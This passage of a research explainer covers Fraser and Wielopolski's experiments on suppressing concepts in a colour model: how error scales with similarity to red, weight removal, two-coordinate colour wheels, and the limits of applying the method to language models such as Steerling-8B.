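Fraser and Wielopolski also predicted how suppression would affect colours between red and its opposites. Suppression removes each vector's component along the red direction, and the length of that component equals the vector's cosine with red. If the decoder responds roughly linearly, the squared error should grow with the square of that cosine. If the cosine also tracks a colour's visible similarity to red, a colour half as similar should have a quarter of red's error, or about 0.07 when red's is 0.28.

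Across test colours, the squared similarity accounted for 99% of the variation in error in the selected model, and for 95% on average over 60 training runs. Even with a good fit, suppressing red should do some damage to orange, and the formula estimates how much. None of the language-model experiments in this section tested a prediction of side effects on related concepts.

Weight removal was less reliable. In the models with repulsion, the error followed the cube of the similarity, a pattern the researchers tried to explain only after observing it. The fit was 98% in the selected model but averaged 86% over 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers selected models partly for this fit, so the averages are a better guide to what another user should expect.

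The method can also reserve more than one coordinate. In another experiment, the researchers confined vivid colours to two coordinates, where the model arranged them in a colour wheel. Removing both coordinates damaged red, lime, cyan and purple but left black, grey and white intact. Reserving two coordinates might also suit concepts such as the days of the week, which a single direction can't represent.

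Colours are an easy case, since their similarity is clear and a few numbers describe them completely. Even so, the researchers found no fixed set of penalty weights that worked, so they watched how the colours were arranged and adjusted the weights over time. Nobody could watch a language model's hidden states this way, because they have thousands of dimensions.

Language models also have more ways to recover a removed concept. In the colour model, all information passes through the layer with the reserved coordinate, but in a language model, later layers could reconstruct the concept from the surrounding words.

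A 4,096-dimensional space is too small to reserve a dimension for each of Steerling-8B's 33,000 labelled concepts, but reserving ten dimensions would use only about 0.2% of it. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest anchoring a handful of safety-critical concepts this way, and propose models the size of GPT-2 as a next step.
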